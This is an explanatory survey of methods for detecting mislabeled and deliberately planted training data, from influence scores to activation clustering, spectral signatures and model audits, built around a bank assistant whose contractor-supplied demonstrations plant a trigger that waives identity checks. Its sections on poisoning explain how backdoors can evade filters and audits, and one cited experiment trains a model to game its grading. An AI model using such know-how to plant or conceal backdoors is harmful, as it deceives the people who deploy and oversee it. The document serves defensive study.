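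The choice of checkpoint matters too. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, used influence on a clean set to look for human labeling mistakes in CIFAR-10N. Detection worked best when the model was most accurate on the clean set and became ineffective once the model had fitted the wrong labels. This happened with both TracIn and an influence function, so better curvature estimates wouldn't fix it. The bank should therefore not rely on the final model alone. Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. They recommend using more than one because different checkpoints revealed errors in different classes. An early checkpoint ranked many mislabeled deer and frogs near the top, while a later one ranked more mislabeled trucks there.

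### Influence as a hypothesis test

Scores also depend on chance events in training. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (*f-INE*, 2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits, then repeated the training with the order of two images of the same class swapped. Existing methods gave one of these images a high influence when it came first and a much lower one when it came second.

Averaging over many runs would help, but an average can hide important differences. Suppose deleting one message always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while deleting another raises it by a full point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The average effect is the same. Panda and colleagues therefore ask how easily a statistical test could tell models trained with an example from models trained without it. Answering this directly would take hundreds of training runs, so their method, f-INE, collects its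 evidence during one:

1. After each epoch, it measures how well the gradients of a random batch that includes the example match the gradient of a test message.
2. It does the same for a random batch without the example, and subtracts a signal from a second model to reduce the general trend.
3. It sets a cutoff between the two collections of values and counts the mistakes. The share of "with" values that look like "without" values is α, and the share of "without" values that look like "with" values is β.
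4. It computes μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It repeats this for other cutoffs and keeps the μ farthest from zero.

A μ of 0 means the two collections overlap completely. With a μ of 2, a cutoff that misjudges 5% of the "with" values still misjudges about 36% of the values in the other collection. Panda and colleagues prove that the combined effect of many small training steps approaches this bell-curve form. But values from successive epochs of one run aren't independent, so μ only approximates what repeated training would give.

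The test made almost no difference in finding mislabeled images. With 20% of the MNIST labels changed at random, f-INE's recall was on average only 0.05% better than TracIn's, and on CIFAR-10 the two performed about equally. Both did better than influence functions.

f-INE helped more with planted answers. Panda and colleagues took LIMA, a small set of demonstrations, and added 50 answers slanted against Joe Biden and 50 with a negative slant on abortion. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on the combined data, the model gave more negative answers on both topics. They then ranked the training examples by their influence on ten test questions per topic. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted Biden answers, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. f-INE's scores also varied 64% less than those of LESS across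 three training runs. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes how outliers with very large gradients seem more influential than they are, a problem LESS avoids by ignoring gradient length.

One planted answer told a story about Biden's childhood with only a hint of criticism. LESS scored it 0.04 because its average effect was tiny, while f-INE scored it 2.64 because it had a strong effect at a few checkpoints. Still, f-INE left nearly 40% of the planted Biden answers outside the top fifth, even though the researchers knew which topics to test. The bank doesn't know about "the blue form", so its trusted set probably wouldn't contain the phrase, and the contractor's demonstrations might have little influence on anything in that set.

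### Groups, costs and gaps in the trusted set

Scores that estimate the effect of deleting one example work poorly on near-copies. If the bank deletes one of the contractor's forty demonstrations, the model still learns the same pattern from the other thirty-nine, so even a perfect estimate of the change would be close to zero. TracIn credits each copy with its own training steps, which Garima and colleagues consider an advantage. Koh and Liang left the influence of whole groups as an open question. f-INE can score a set of examples together, so the bank could use it to test everything that one contractor uploaded.

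Computation and storage are another obstacle. BERT-base, a small language model by current standards, has 110 million weights, so its full Hessian would have about 12 million billion entries. Researchers therefore approximate it or restrict the calculation to a few layers. TracIn doesn't use a Hessian, but it requires a gradient for every example at every checkpoint. Panda and colleagues made these gradients smaller for Llama by training only a small set of added weights and compressing each gradient to 8,192 numbers. With 100 checkpoints, storing the compressed gradients for the bank's 10,003 messages would take about 33 gigabytes, which is manageable, but storing them for billions of pretraining texts would not be.

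The hardest gap to fill in the trusted set is the rare kinds of message it lacks. If the bank picks 300 of its messages at random to check, they have only about a 9% chance of including any of its three credit-score questions. Moving one of the three into the trusted set would leave two for training, so finding new ones in the archive would be better. For the deposit-box message, staff could write a few similar requests and tag them by the bank's rules, but anyone who knows the rules well enough to do that can check the original tag directly.

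## When the bad examples were planted

An influence score can miss the contractor's demonstrations because the bank's trusted set never mentions "the blue form". Many other scores can miss them because they flag examples that are hard to learn, such as a message with a clerk's wrong tag. But anyone who plants an example wants the model to learn it, and usually supplies several that share a pattern. Researchers call the hidden behavior a backdoor and the pattern that sets it off, here "the blue form", the trigger.

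### Planted examples can look easy

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) compares the training loss on planted and clean images for nine attacks. In every case, the average loss on the planted images fell much faster during the first few epochs, and it fell faster for more effective attacks. A trigger is a simple clue that always comes with the same label, so a network can learn it before learning to recognize a bird. A filter that deletes examples with high losses will therefore tend to keep the planted examples and delete valid ones that are rare or complex.

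Held-out predictions have a similar weakness. If the bank splits its demonstrations into ten parts, each part will contain about four of the contractor's forty, and the model that scores those four will have trained on the other thirty-six. It may well have learned to waive the identity check, in which case it will assign the planted answers a high probability. Second-split forgetting doesn't help either, because about twenty of the forty will be in the second half and keep reinforcing the pattern.

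The bank can't fix this by flagging low losses instead, since its routine balance queries also have low losses early in training. Flagging low losses would also miss some planted examples, because the results for the nine attacks are averages and individual planted images can still have a high loss. *BackdoorBench* (2024) also found that the loss usually fell faster on planted images than on clean ones, but with one attack it was sometimes no lower.

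An attacker may not need a trigger. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes attacks that make a model fail on one kind of input, and uses a mixture model like Feldman's to show how few examples they can require. Suppose n examples come from k separate subpopulations, and the trained model's output on each subpopulation depends only on the examples from that subpopulation. Then some attack with at most n/k added examples will change the trained model more often than not. With 10,000 messages of 2,000 kinds, that is five messages. This is a worst case, and some subpopulations were hard to attack in the paper's experiments. But the bank has only three credit-score messages, so five planted ones with a different tag would outnumber them, and a filter would then flag the three correct messages as errors.

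### Activation clustering

Because planted examples usually have companions, a defender can look for suspicious groups instead of single outliers. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed a way to do this without any trusted data:

1. Train a network on the untrusted dataset.
2. Record each example's embedding from the last hidden layer.
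3. Sort the embeddings by label, and reduce each one to about ten numbers.
4. Split each label's examples into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearer of two centers.
5. Check whether either cluster looks poisoned.

Suppose an attacker adds marked stop signs to a dataset and labels them "speed limit". The trained network predicts "speed limit" for these images because it detects a stop sign plus the mark, but it predicts "speed limit" for a real speed-limit sign because it detects the features of that sign. The two groups therefore get the same prediction but have different embeddings, so they separate in embedding space.

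K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean label, which is why the last step is necessary. Chen and colleagues suggest checking whether one cluster is unusually small or whether the two are unusually far apart. The check they found most reliable is to remove a cluster, train a new network on everything else, and use it to classify the removed examples. They then compute

l / p,

where l is the number of removed examples that get their recorded label back, and p is the number that get the most common other label. If the ratio is below 1, they treat the cluster as poisoned.

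When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was planted, the clusters separated planted from valid images almost perfectly, while clustering the raw pixels was right only 59% of the time. Among film reviews labeled "negative", the smaller cluster contained 479 reviews, and its most typical words included "good", "fun" and the made-up word that served as the trigger.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether natural variety within a class would make the method less accurate. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and planted other digits in it, and accuracy stayed above 99.8%. They attribute this to the merged digits' embeddings staying close together, since the network never had to distinguish a 7 from an 8.

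That is reassuring for large subgroups, but not for small ones. When Chen and colleagues clustered clean classes, the smaller cluster always held at least 30% of the class. The new network could still learn the label from the rest of the class, so it gave most of the removed examples their original label. If a small valid subpopulation is removed, the network may have no other examples from which to learn its label.

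Suppose the bank has 500 messages tagged "close account", and 40 of them are about the accounts of dead relatives. These 40 share words such as "estate" and "probate", so they may well form their own cluster, with 8% of the messages. The bank removes them and retrains. The new model has never trained on a message about an estate, and it tags 10 of the 40 "close account", 25 "transfer" and 5 something else. The ratio of "close account" to "transfer" is 10/25 = 0.4, so the check flags the cluster as poisoned. Forty planted messages could produce the same numbers. The clustering is still useful, because it gives the bank 40 related messages to read together.

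### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also look for a separate group in the embeddings, but they rank examples instead of splitting them into clusters. For each label, their method finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, and gives every example the score

score(x) = ((r(x) − r̄) · v)²,

where r(x) is the example's embedding, r̄ is the average embedding for that label and v is the direction. If the defender expects at most m planted examples, the method removes the 1.5m highest scores under every label and retrains.

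A toy case with one-number embeddings shows why this works. Among messages with the same label, 95 ordinary ones have the embedding 0 and 5 planted ones have the embedding 20. The average is 1, so the ordinary messages score 1² = 1 and the planted ones score 19² = 361.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate two groups if

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the groups' average embeddings, ε is the smaller group's share of the label, and σ² limits how much either group varies in any direction. A group that makes up 5% of a label has to be about 11 standard deviations from the rest to be sure of meeting this condition, and a group that makes up 1% about 24. The method may also succeed at shorter distances. Nothing in the proof depends on how the smaller group got into the dataset. If the five messages at 20 are correctly tagged questions about estates, they score 361 as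 well.

In the experiments on CIFAR-10, 250 planted images under one label were enough to make a network misclassify about 90% of test images that contained the trigger. After removal and retraining, the rate was usually close to that of a network trained on clean data. However, removing 375 images (1.5 × 250) from each of the ten classes discards 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are valid. Because the removed images are the farthest from average along the main direction, many of the valid ones are probably unusual.

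### Later tests of both methods

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 and a set of small chest X-rays, with five training runs for each setting. The program flagged only clusters that held at most 35% of a label's examples.

| Dataset | Share planted | AUC of spectral signatures | Recall of activation clustering |
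|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0% |

Both methods failed on CIFAR-10 when the attack was largest, although the trigger worked on 97% of test images. All 5,000 planted images had the same label as 5,000 genuine ones, so neither group was small enough for the program to flag. Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures failed, but the toy case suggests a reason. With 50 messages at 0 and 50 at 20, the average is 10 and every message scores 100, so the scores cannot separate the two groups.

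When CIFAR-10 contained no planted images, activation clustering flagged nothing in three runs, but it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in two other runs. The runs differed only in their random seed. Tamang suggests that the network may sometimes separate near-duplicates or visual subclasses within a class, but didn't check this.

Similarly, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that, on a standard measure of how well two clusters separate, many sets of clean images scored higher than sets that contained backdoor images. *GradSentry* (2026), which proposes a filter for fine-tuning data, warns that clustering methods may force examples into abnormal groups even when the whole dataset is clean. The bank should therefore run any clustering filter on data it trusts, to learn how many false alarms to expect.

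### Why a trigger can look like any other feature

The trouble with small valid groups is one case of a more general problem. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data, and that nobody can tell it from a natural feature without making assumptions.

In one of their two illustrations, they added hats to some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A network trained on the altered dataset was more likely to predict "cat" for a photograph of something else if the photograph contained a hat. Yet the altered photographs were still correctly labeled, and some real cats wear hats. It's unclear why a detector should flag these photographs and keep a genuine one of a cat in a hat.

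In the other illustration, nobody changes the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an unrelated photograph can make an ordinary network trained on ImageNet predict "tennis ball". An attacker could use the ball as a trigger, even though the training examples responsible are just photographs of tennis balls. Deer antlers have a similar effect on networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Feldman's singletons are hard to judge because the dataset has no similar examples to compare them with. When bad examples may have been planted, even many similar examples don't help, because an attacker can supply those too. To know that someone altered the cat photographs, the bank would need evidence such as a record of where the photographs came from.

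Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defenses by the assumptions they make, and explain how each assumption can fail:

| Assumption | How a defense uses it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Planted examples stand apart from clean ones in the embeddings | Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for the separate group | An attacker who expects this defense can make the two groups overlap |
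| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small mark | The defense searches for patterns of that form | The trigger has another form, such as a hat |
| Planted examples don't make the model better at clean ones | The defense looks for groups of examples that don't help the rest | The planted examples have correct labels, so they help too |
| Every feature the model needs appears in more examples than an attacker can plant | The defense trains models on separate parts of the data and combines them, so that a few planted examples can't change the result | The model also needs features that appear in only a few examples |

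*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) similarly notes that the embeddings of inputs with a trigger may overlap substantially with those of clean inputs, so looking for generic outliers isn't enough. The last assumption in the table conflicts directly with Feldman's theory. To be safe against forty planted demonstrations, the bank's assistant would have to ignore nearly everything it could learn from only forty examples, including how to answer questions about credit scores.

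### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues prefer a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they first define

g(k) = the average output on examples with the feature, when the training set contains exactly k examples with that feature.

The output is the model's margin for the recorded label, measured on examples it didn't train on. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

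s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Suppose the margin on prompts that mention the blue form is −2 when no training example mentions it, and +3 when forty do. The margin rises by 5, so at some point adding a single example must raise it by at least 5/40 = 0.125. Similarly, any effective trigger has to be strong at some number of examples, because the model must go from not reacting to it to reacting reliably.

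Khaddaj and colleagues formally assume that, at one chosen value of k, the trigger is stronger than every other feature that appears in the same number of examples. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defense would have no reason to flag the weaker one first. This makes sense for someone who only wants to block attacks, but if a dataset contains no attack, the strongest feature may be a valid rare group that the model badly needs. Their own example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, where one more photograph quickly improves accuracy on that breed.

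To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. They used these networks to estimate how much including each image in training changes the output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly raise the output on one another and have little effect on the rest. An exact search would take too long, so they ran many approximate ones and scored each image by how often it appeared in the results.

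They tested this on eight attacks. The scores had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.96. Without a defense, the networks correctly classified between 11% and 76% of test images that contained the trigger. After the researchers removed the highest-scoring images and retrained, accuracy on images with the trigger rose to between 83% and 85% in every test. With activation clustering, it was below 20% in three of the tests, and with spectral signatures, it was below 14% in two.

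The method has several limits:

- **Wrong value of k.** In a test with 5% planted images, half of the dataset already contained enough of them for the networks to learn the trigger fully. One more made no difference, so the trigger's strength was close to zero, and estimated strength separated planted from clean images with an AUC of only 0.61. Training on random 30% subsets raised this to 0.99, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which size to use.
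- **Loss of valid data.** The researchers usually removed 10% of the training set, even when only 1.5% was planted. That is 5,000 images for 750 planted ones, so at least 4,250 valid images went too. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points, and they didn't measure what happened to rare kinds of image.
- **A cheaper rival.** An older method, which assumes that planted examples don't help with clean ones, did better on images with the trigger in six of the eight tests. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by less than a point.

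### How many planted documents it takes

Many filters need the defender to guess what share of the data is bad, but share seems to be the wrong measure for language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted documents meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

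The same held for fine-tuning. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, an attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A bank that doubles its archive therefore won't necessarily halve the danger from the contractor's forty demonstrations.

For the largest models, the 250 planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If ordinary documents were about as long as the planted ones, the dataset contained roughly 155 million documents. A filter that flagged 1% of them would flag about 1.55 million. Even if it caught all 250 planted documents, only about one flag in 6,200 would be correct.

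Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviors and didn't check whether backdoors planted at this stage would survive the later training that makes a model safe and helpful. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Their figure of 250 poisoned documents isn't a safe limit for other attacks.

### Anomaly filters on planted demonstrations

A fine-tuning dataset is much smaller, so a filter has a better chance of catching planted examples there. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested this with 100 planted demonstrations among 5,040 ordinary ones about mathematics. The planted ones made the model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. The researchers ran three anomaly detectors, which look for unusual text, on the prompts, the answers, and both together. They set the cutoffs to flag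 2% of the examples, about the share that was planted, which a real defender wouldn't know.

The best of the nine setups applied a detector called CVDD to the answers. It found 39% of the planted demonstrations, and 37% of its flags were correct. Five of the other setups found none. The remaining three found about 2%, 14% and 40%, but the one that found 40% was correct in only 2% of its flags.

They also used a language model to check whether each demonstration was relevant, responsive, safe and respectful of privacy. This caught only 4% of the planted demonstrations. Each one looked reasonable because it was on topic and contained nothing harmful. The contractor's answers would be slightly easier for the bank to catch, because an employee who knows the rules would notice the missing identity check.

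### Clean data can strengthen planted data

Suppose the bank tests the contractor's demonstrations by training a small model on them alone. Even if the model behaves normally, the files may still be harmful. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some planted examples had little or no effect on their own but created a backdoor when combined with clean examples of the same kind.

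In the main experiment, the planted examples were 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. A model told to answer in German wrote the lists, but none of them contained a German word. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists for other users, written without the German instruction, the student answered 72% of Michael's ordinary questions in German but never used German with anyone else. Training on the planted lists alone for the same number of steps did not produce this effect.

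They found the same thing in other settings. In one, the planted examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under a system prompt that asked it to. Training on these examples alone raised the share of misaligned answers under that prompt only from 4.3% to 6.7%. When they made up just a fifth of a training set of the same size, the share rose to 15.7%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the planted data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the student can't tell which of them goes with the behavior. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger show that it isn't the task. In their formula, the share of the behavior that the student shows after the trigger is

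L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p is the number of planted examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 planted examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task gives 0.76.

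When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. With 100,000 clean lists, the student needed at least about 500 planted examples to learn the backdoor. With enough planted lists, one of the models learned it without any clean data.

These experiments used small models and data the researchers built themselves, so it's unclear how often this would happen in practice. But the bank's archive has the right structure for it. All forty of the contractor's demonstrations involve an identity check and the blue form, while hundreds of ordinary ones involve the check without the form. The bank should therefore test the contractor's files together with the rest of its data. It could train one assistant with the contractor's files and one without, then compare their answers to new prompts that reuse phrases from those files. f-INE would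 also suit this test because it can score a set of examples together.

A finished model can pass a backdoor test even when its training data contain planted examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a test that tries 21 phrases as possible triggers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most effective phrase scored 0.02 for a model trained with five planted examples, the same as for a clean model. With 25 planted examples, it scored 1.00. The result for the first model was correct, since it had no working backdoor, but the five planted examples were still in the dataset, and adding a few more could make them effective.

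### Auditing the finished model

If the bank buys a fine-tuned model, it may not be able to inspect the training data at all. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, developed an audit for this case that compares the answers of the fine-tuned model with those of the base model it came from. It looks for attacks that work without a trigger phrase, where the model inserts certain content whenever it does a particular task, such as writing verse. The audit has two stages:

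1. It gives both models prompts from 141 tasks, measures how much their probabilities for the next word differ, and keeps the three tasks with the largest differences.
2. For each of these tasks, it collects many answers from both models and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

Sun and colleagues tried the audit on 108 models trained with planted examples, and it identified the right task for 56. Many of the others had hardly learned the planted behavior. Among the 53 models where the attack had clearly worked, the audit identified the right task for 45. A phrase the audit finds is also a useful search term for anyone who has the training data.

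The false alarms came from ordinary training. The audit flagged one of 30 clean models because the model kept using the phrase "make sure" when it summarized dialogues, a task it had trained on. In another set of 48 clean models, the audit flagged one that used the word "record" in almost every answer on the task it had learned. Neither expression appeared in the base model's answers, so both met the audit's definition of planted content.

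The first stage prevents many more false alarms like these. When Sun and colleagues skipped it and searched all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. But the first stage can discard the right task. When they trained 12 of the poisoned models on 40 or 100 ordinary tasks instead of 20, the audit identified the right task for at most two of them, compared with eight before. The audit also depends on having the attacked task on its list. When they left that task off, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

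In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) show how to check whether an apparent backdoor detection comes from ordinary training. They compared backdoored models with their base models, using methods that search the weights, internal activations or output probabilities for telltale words. For each backdoored model, they also trained a control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. For example, one method ranked the trigger near the top of its list for the backdoored model, but just as high for the control, which had learned to recognize the phrase without learning any bad behavior.

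The bank can use the same kind of control on its own data. Trusted staff would write new answers to the contractor's forty prompts, and the bank would train a second assistant on the same data except for those answers. If an audit flags "the blue form" in both assistants, it has only found an unusual phrase. If only the original assistant waives the identity check when a customer mentions the form, the contractor's answers are the cause.

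## Demonstrations and preference pairs for language models

Training a second assistant for comparison makes sense for the forty answers the bank already distrusts. But the bank also has thousands of other demonstrations and preference pairs that may contain ordinary mistakes, and most of the scores described so far were designed for tags.

### Why scores for tags don't carry over

Confident learning needs many examples with the same label, and the area under the margin needs a fixed list of competing labels. Written answers meet neither requirement, because two demonstrations rarely have the same answer and nobody can list all the alternatives.

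A prompt can also have many right answers. Suppose a customer reports a lost card, and a model spreads its probability evenly over 50 good replies. Each good reply then has a probability of 1/50 and a loss of about 3.9, which is high enough to make a tag look very suspicious.

Loss also depends on an answer's length and style, not just its content. Summing the loss over tokens makes long answers look worse than short ones. Averaging avoids that, but it can make a false statement hard to detect. If an answer has 200 tokens with a loss of about 1 each, and a wrong fee raises the loss on one token to 5, the average rises by only 0.02. An unusually formal style that adds 0.3 to every token raises the average by 0.3, which is 15 times as much.

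### Reducible loss

One remedy is to subtract the loss that a well-taught model would still have. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, proposed this score for choosing what to train on next:

reducible loss = loss under the current model − loss under a model trained on trusted data.

The idea is instead to find the example that would most lower the loss on the trusted set if the model learned it now. Testing this directly would take a separate training run for every candidate. Bayes' rule makes that unnecessary, because for an ideal learner, learning the example lowers the loss on the trusted set by exactly as much as learning the trusted set lowers the loss on the example. The bank can therefore train one model on its trusted answers and use it to score everything else. That model hasn't trained on the rest of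 the archive, so it is only an approximation, and the score can be negative.

Partway through training, three demonstrations that the assistant hasn't trained on yet might have these average losses:

| Demonstration | Current model | Model trained on trusted data | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: a correct answer about replacing a lost card | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong: an answer that advises waiting two weeks before reporting a lost card | 2.4 | 2.5 | −0.1 |
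| Rare: a correct answer about a dead relative's deposit box | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Training on the trusted answers makes the second model much better at predicting the ordinary answer, because they show how to deal with lost cards. It doesn't help with the wrong answer, because the trusted answers all say to block the card at once, or with the deposit-box answer, because none of them is about inheritance. A filter that keeps only scores above 0.2 would delete both. If the trusted set contained a few answers about inherited accounts, the second model's loss on the deposit-box answer might fall to 1.4. That answer's reducible loss would then be 1.2, the highest of the three.

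Answers that the current model has already learned also score low. A routine balance answer with losses of 0.3 and 0.2 has a reducible loss of 0.1, the same as the deposit-box answer. The bank can recognize the learned answers by their low current loss.

### Putting the trusted examples in the prompt

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, found a way to avoid training the second model. A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, so they compute

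score = loss on the answer − loss on the answer with trusted examples in the prompt,

using the current model both times. For each candidate, they put in the three trusted examples with the most similar embeddings.

They then used the scores to weight examples instead of deleting any. In each training batch, the highest-scoring example gets a weight of 1, the lowest gets 0, and the rest are scaled proportionally in between. If the three demonstrations above formed a batch and this method gave them the same scores as before, the ordinary answer would get 1, the wrong one 0 and the rare one 0.2. The model would still learn something from the rare answer, unless it had the lowest score in its batch.

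Zhang and colleagues tested this on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A language model judged which of two answers was closer in meaning to a reference answer. When trained on demonstrations, the reweighted models won 71% to 85% of comparisons with ordinarily trained ones. They did about as well as models weighted by the original reducible loss, and the scoring added only 1.5% to the training time instead of 10%. Reweighting also beat filtering. Models trained only on the top quarter of examples won 49% of comparisons with the reweighted model, and those trained on the top half won 41%.

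These win rates measure how close the model comes to answers like those in the trusted set, so they wouldn't reveal damage to kinds of questions the set leaves out. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how that damage could happen. They took trusted examples only from the sports section of a question-and-answer site, and training examples about sports then scored higher on average than those on other topics. Those scores are useful for someone who wants a sports assistant, but a bank that treated low scores as errors would mistake valid answers on other topics, such as health, for wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an unrepresentative trusted set may make the model worse on new data.

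The prompt version may also favor answers for their style. Three trusted answers in the bank's usual tone make any other answer in that tone easier for the model to predict, including one that states a false fee.

### Which faults in a demonstration do harm

A flagged demonstration may have something wrong with it that hardly matters. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three kinds of fault by adding them to 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples. One kind replaces the correct answer with a wrong one. The others put typing errors or grammatical errors into the input and leave the answer alone. These are the results for Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, at the 40% level:

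| Task | Clean data | Wrong answers | Typing errors | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging reviews (accuracy) | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Answering questions (F1) | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |

Wrong answers also did the most harm with the two other models, though individual results are rough. Llama-2-7B scored 52.2 on question answering with 30% wrong answers and 73.9 with 40%, probably because of chance differences between training runs.

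Customers' misspelled messages may get unusual embeddings or high losses, but these results give the bank little reason to delete them. Its reviewers should focus on the answers instead. The experiment doesn't show how much harm a plausible mistake would do, because the wrong answers to questions and the wrong translations came from unrelated examples. It also doesn't show what happens when the answers contain typing errors.

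### The margin of a preference pair

A preference pair is closer to a tagged message, because its label has only two possible values. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a common way to train on such pairs without building a separate reward model, which is a model that scores answers. DPO works with this margin:

m = β × [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))].

Here a is the answer recorded as better and b is the other one. π(a) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer a, and π₀(a) is the probability it gave before preference training began. In words, the margin is how much more the training has raised the preferred answer than the rejected one. The constant β sets the scale, and the main experiments below use 0.01. The loss is

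loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the log-probability of answer a then rises by 30 and the log-probability of answer b falls by 20, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. Comparing each answer with the starting model removes much of the effect of length, since a long answer has a low probability both before and after training.

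When a model hasn't trained on a pair, a negative margin means that what it learned from other pairs favors the rejected answer. The label may be reversed, or the pair may be valid but too hard for the model. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) reviews 13 methods for cleaning preference data, which find suspect pairs with a language-model judge, a reward model or simple rules. They then remove those pairs or flip their labels, and both do harm if the original label was right.

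### Dropping the hardest pairs

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that many of these pairs are valid but beyond the model's ability. They measured a pair's difficulty by its held-out DPO loss, averaged over three random splits of the dataset into halves.

Models learned test pairs in much the same order across 40 training runs with different models and subsets of the data. The correlation between held-out loss and the average time to learn a pair was more than 0.92.

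Selective DPO trains only on the easiest pairs. In a test on UltraFeedback, a large set of answers with AI-generated ratings, it used the easiest half. A judge then compared the trained models' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge preferred Mistral-7B's answers 12.5% of the time when it was trained on all the pairs and 28.9% when it was trained on the easiest half. For Llama-3-8B, the win rate rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. Selective DPO tends to favor longer answers, and after a correction for length the gains are smaller but still large, at 12 and 6.7 points.

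However, Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 30.4% with all the pairs to 14.5% with the easiest half. Gao and colleagues explain that many of the hard pairs involved mathematics, and that the model often gave the right number in a conversational style that the scoring program didn't accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models lost between 1 and 6 points. If the bank judged its assistant only by how much people liked its answers, it could miss a similar loss on questions about foreign refunds.

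### What happened when they flipped the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues also tested whether wrong labels made the hardest pairs harmful. They flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs and trained again, which should have helped if most of those labels were wrong. Performance still dropped, so they concluded that label errors weren't the main cause.

The test used one model, Mistral-7B, and one small dataset from the company Argilla, which Gao and colleagues describe as high-quality. A noisier dataset might give a different result. Flipping the labels could also produce no gain even if many of the hard pairs are mislabeled. Suppose 40 of 100 hard pairs have reversed labels. Flipping all 100 corrects 40 and spoils 60, so errors rise from 40 to 60. Flipping reduces the number of errors only if more than half the pairs are mislabeled. The test is therefore evidence against the idea that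 most of the hardest pairs are mislabeled, but 30% or 40% of them still could be.

The pairs that Gao and colleagues reproduce look like a mixture of errors and complex examples. The researchers judged two of the three pairs with the highest loss to be mislabeled. In one, the user asked for punctuation in a short headline. The preferred answer added a long description of the Alaskan coast, while the rejected one gave only the punctuated headline. Three pairs at about the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance began to fall, all had correct labels. Their tasks included adding two long numbers and translating from Japanese into Filipino. These are only six pairs, but they suggest that complex examples become common at a lower loss than errors do.

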